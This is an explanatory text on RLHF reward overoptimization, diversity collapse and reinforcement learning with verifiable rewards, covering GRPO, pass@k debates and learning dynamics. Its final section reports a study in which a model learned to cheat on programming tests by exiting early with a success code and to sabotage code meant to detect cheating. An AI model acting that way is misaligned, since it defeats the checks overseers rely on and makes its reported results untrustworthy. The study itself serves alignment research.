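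The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gold score followed

R = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to zero when d = 5. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the score fell.

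Regression to the mean explains part of this. Suppose that the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both bell-shaped with the same variance. Answers that score 4 points above the mean on the reward model will then average only 2 points above the mean on the gold score, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive noise. But under these assumptions the gold score should keep rising, only more slowly than the reward model's score, so noise alone does not explain the fall.

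Distribution shift is a likely cause. The reward model was trained on answers from the original model, so it has to extrapolate as the policy's answers become less like those. The rent line has the same weakness for flats much larger than those in the data, but nobody builds flats to get a high predicted rent, whereas training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

More human data helps. The reward models of Gao, Schulman and Hilton did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily beyond that. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how much worse a tuned policy does in general than on its training data. The bound shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples, as in many regression problems. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features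 that the data cover well, so the bound doesn't apply directly to a policy that has moved far from its data.

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty made training stop closer to the original model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold scores also came from a model that scored answers consistently, whereas real people disagree with each other.

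The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

### Loss of diversity

The formula for π* also predicts when tuning will make a model's answers less varied. In the table of endings, entropy first rises from 0.90 to 1.09, because a mild reward for rare endings makes the three more equally likely, then falls to 0.22 as β shrinks. When β is small, even small differences in reward are enough to reduce variety. With β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an answer by 7.4. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues argued in 2026 that, with commonly used settings, the objective specifies a narrow distribution, so variety would collapse even if training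 worked perfectly.

Measurements on real models agree. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists low entropy as a typical feature of models trained with RLHF. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question on which tuned models had made confident errors. In 68% of cases, the models kept giving the same wrong answer. This makes errors harder to detect, because a common method is to sample several answers and distrust the model if they disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that method scored 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones for base models, which is fairly good, but only 0.51 for tuned models.

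Less variety does not always hurt the user, because many of a base model's varied answers are irrelevant or incoherent. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only the differences among answers that are good enough to use. By that measure, preference-tuned models produced more variety than base models because more of their answers were usable, even though their wording and sentence structure were more uniform.

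## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A program can score an answer to a maths problem by comparing it with the known solution, and can score code by running tests on it. Developers can therefore train a model on these tasks without a reward model fitted to human preferences. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they use it to train models that reason at length before answering. Its updates closely resemble those of next-token training. The main difference is that the model writes its own training text, which affects what it can learn.

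### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a base model by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Simple rules checked the final answers in mathematics, and a compiler ran the code against tests. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for putting its reasoning and conclusion inside the required tags. Training lasted 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

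The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches without being shown how.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. An answer's weight in the update, called its advantage, is

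Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step also becomes more likely if the final answer is right.

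### Policy gradient as weighted likelihood

The average reward for a question is J = Σ π(y)r(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y and r(y) is its reward. Only π depends on the model's weights, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Therefore

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)],

where the average is over answers that the model itself writes. This is the policy gradient. Maximum likelihood uses the average of ∇log π(y) over answers in a data set. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a reinforcement learning step is the same as a maximum likelihood step on the model's own correct answers, apart from the step size.

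Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used both kinds of training on a trillion-parameter model. They first trained a base model by reinforcement learning, with advantages as the weights in the loss. They then collected the trained model's shortest correct answers, removed redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result with ordinary cross-entropy, which is a regression. Accuracy on AIME 2026 was 84.2% after the first stage and 88.1% after the second.

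Subtracting the mean reward makes the updates less noisy and gives wrong answers negative weights. A weighted regression on fixed data can't handle negative weights in general, because the loss may have no minimum. An answer with a weight of −0.58 contributes 0.58 log π(y) to the loss, which falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore restrict how much each batch can change the model and then draw new answers. A negative weight also doesn't indicate what the model should have written instead.

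The training data change as the model changes, which affects the result even when every correct answer earns the same reward. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The model has a separate score for each, and we follow the exact gradient of the average reward until the model is right 99% of the time.

| Answer | Start | Maximum likelihood on the initial correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
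|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B (correct) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C (wrong) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 |

Maximum likelihood keeps the original 3 to 1 ratio between the probabilities of A and B. Reinforcement learning raises it to about 10 to 1 and leaves B less likely than at the start. Because the model writes A more often, A's score grows faster, which makes the model write A more often still. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as one explanation for the loss of variety in trained models.

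### Why exploration matters

Unlike in pretraining, the model has to produce a correct answer before it can learn from one.

Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The log-likelihood of a demonstrated correct answer has gradient 1 − p, and the expected reward has gradient p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the gradients are 0.99 and 0.0099. The second is a hundred times smaller because only one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

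With very small steps at the same learning rate, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% takes 5.6 units of time with demonstrations and 108 with rewards. Starting from 0.01%, it takes 10 units with demonstrations and about 10,000 with rewards. With rewards, the success rate stays below 1% for 99% of that time, so a graph of it would show a long plateau followed by a sudden jump. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory of such plateaus and jumps in language models.

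GRPO partly compensates for this by dividing by the standard deviation. With a large group of answers, the gradient at p = 0.01 becomes √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.1. But with 16 answers per question, 85% of groups at this p contain no correct answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that every reward in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. This is most likely to happen on the problems that the model most needs to learn from.

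Rewarding partial solutions can help a model learn. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on an old computer game, using a programming language they had invented. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests each solution passed helped at first, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions.

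The researchers then used partial credit as a warm-up before rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. The rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole test set. Training with partial credit had enabled the model to occasionally write a complete solution, which the final stage could reinforce.

### Does this training only re-weight what the base model could do?

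Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

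*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate (pass@1) on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

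The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did raise its success rate at every number of attempts, so model size alone did not explain the limit.

Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Of 25 hard school maths questions that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers could check only six AIME questions, and five had such a solution. The programming results are more convincing, since guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every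 test.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, and concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model's distribution, though they tested this on only two problems. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense all training only changes the probabilities of texts the model could already produce. In practice, it matters whether the base model would produce the solution in a feasible number of attempts.

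One reply is that most training runs were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) trained a small reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It reports average gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are pass@1 results, so greater reliability alone could explain them. Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment is stronger evidence for new abilities, since the model had failed 12,800 attempts before training. But the experiment needed a special reward and an artificial task.

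Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so further training on that problem can't raise it but can make its answers less varied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

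Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during reinforcement learning, but more became unsolvable. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, so a second test of the same model would often give a different result.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, so these problems still affected the weights. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. A refined version solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for ordinary GRPO. On the other three benchmarks, its pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's. The method clearly limits the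 loss in pass@256, but the evidence that it adds new abilities is weaker.

Cai and colleagues obtained larger gains by combining reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher. In each of three rounds, they trained the model to imitate the teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the limit of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitation can add abilities, but because the method includes imitation, it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

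Tang and colleagues conclude from their trillion-parameter model that both sides are partly right. They describe an early phase in which the model learns to solve new problems, and a longer one in which it becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test in which the model did not learn to solve new problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result, though they accept that a different training method might have worked.

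Ordinary reinforcement learning runs on small models seem mostly to increase reliability, often while making rare solutions less likely. Reinforcement learning can also produce abilities that the starting model effectively lacked, if training gives the model some way to reach a first success. Most detailed comparisons use models far smaller than the best current ones, so they don't establish how often this happens in the largest training runs.

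### How far the training moves a model

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the token choices that make a trained model better. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. Both models read the same text at every step. If their most likely next tokens differed, a program used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled a token from the base model.

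The base and trained models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but using the trained model's choices at those positions recovered 90.5% of its gain in pass@1. These few changes had a large effect because each token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Answers averaged 3,248 tokens for the base model, 6,217 for the combination and 6,504 for the trained model.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
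|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base and trained models perform equally well at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The combined system does better than the trained model, so a system can make the useful choices learned in training without losing as much variety as the trained model did. The combined system's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, and it runs two models at every step.

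Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also tends to write "Wait" before checking its work. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at set places, accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%, because the word helps only where there is something to check.

They also tested whether the gain comes from making likely answers more likely. They used a method that aims to sample from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which favours whole answers to which the model already assigns high probability. This did not consistently improve results on AIME. Reinforcement learning is therefore more selective, as expected, since its weights depend on whether answers are correct. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that training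 changed the distribution of outputs but not the representations of arithmetic errors.

Developers often use a KL penalty, as in RLHF, to limit how far training moves the model, but the penalty may not keep the final model close to the original. DeepSeek used a small penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the exact optimum from the previous section applies to at most one 400-step period, and the model could drift further in each. Tang and colleagues found that training of a smaller model collapsed without a penalty, but they removed the penalty in a later stage. In one comparison by Yue and colleagues, adding a penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so staying close to a reference model does not always preserve rare solutions.

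### Reinforcement learning through the neural tangent kernel

The tools of kernel regression still apply to a single step of this training. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the change in a model's predictions as a sum over the answers it has just written. Each token in those answers contributes

reward × kernel × (sampled token − predicted probabilities),

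where the sampled token is coded as 1 and all others as 0. In regression, the last factor would be the target minus the prediction. Here the model's own sample takes the place of the target, and the reward sets the size and direction of the step.

The last layer contributes one part of the kernel, which equals the inner product of two contexts' features. Suppose a model writes a token to which it assigned a probability of 0.1, in a context with features (1, 2), and receives a reward of 1. The inner product of these features with themselves is 5, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the update to the last layer raises that token's score in this context by 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45. In another context, with features (2, 1), the inner product is 4, so the same token's score rises by 0.36, whether or not the token is suitable there.

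Tomihari found that features in real models often point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. If no inner product between features is negative, this part of the kernel raises a rewarded token more than any other token in every context. The model then becomes more confident in what it already tends to write. Supervised training also raises the token in the current example, but the frequencies in the data determine how far its probability should rise.

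In Tomihari's experiments, the entropy of the first token fell steadily during training. After one pass over the data, it was 1.52 for a model trained on high-reward examples and 2.44 for one trained on low-reward examples. The rewards came from a model of human preferences, so these experiments don't directly test training on mathematics or code. The analysis recomputes the kernel from the current weights at each step, so it gives no formula for the final model, as it would in the lazy regime.

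### What the trained policy is

Reinforcement learning produces a policy that tends to write answers that score well. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against concluding from this that the policy wants reward. A comment on *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* explains his view by comparing reward to a chisel, because reward shapes the policy without becoming its goal. Davis makes a similar point about loss functions.

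The policy gradient supports Turner's argument, because reward enters it only as a weight on answers that the model wrote. Two reward functions that agree on all of those answers produce the same model, even if they differ on others. Another commenter gives the example of a drug that would bring an agent a high reward. If the agent never took the drug in training, we have no particular reason to expect it to seek the drug later, even if it knows about the reward.

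The first commenter thinks Turner's objection goes too far. On the training tasks, a perfectly trained policy would behave as if it pursued the reward, just as a perfectly trained network would act as if it were minimizing its loss. But perfect training is hard to achieve, because a policy that never finds a first success can get stuck far from the best score. This happened in the puzzle experiment before the researchers added partial credit.

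Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, is a test of both arguments. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described training a model on documents that explained ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program with a success code before the tests could run. They then applied reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked, and the model learned to use them.

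On the training tasks, the reward predicted the model's behaviour better than the purpose of the tasks did, which fits the reply to Turner. But the model also misbehaved in other settings, for example by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating, although the training had never rewarded this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions learned to cheat for reward, so the reward alone could not explain why they behaved differently elsewhere.
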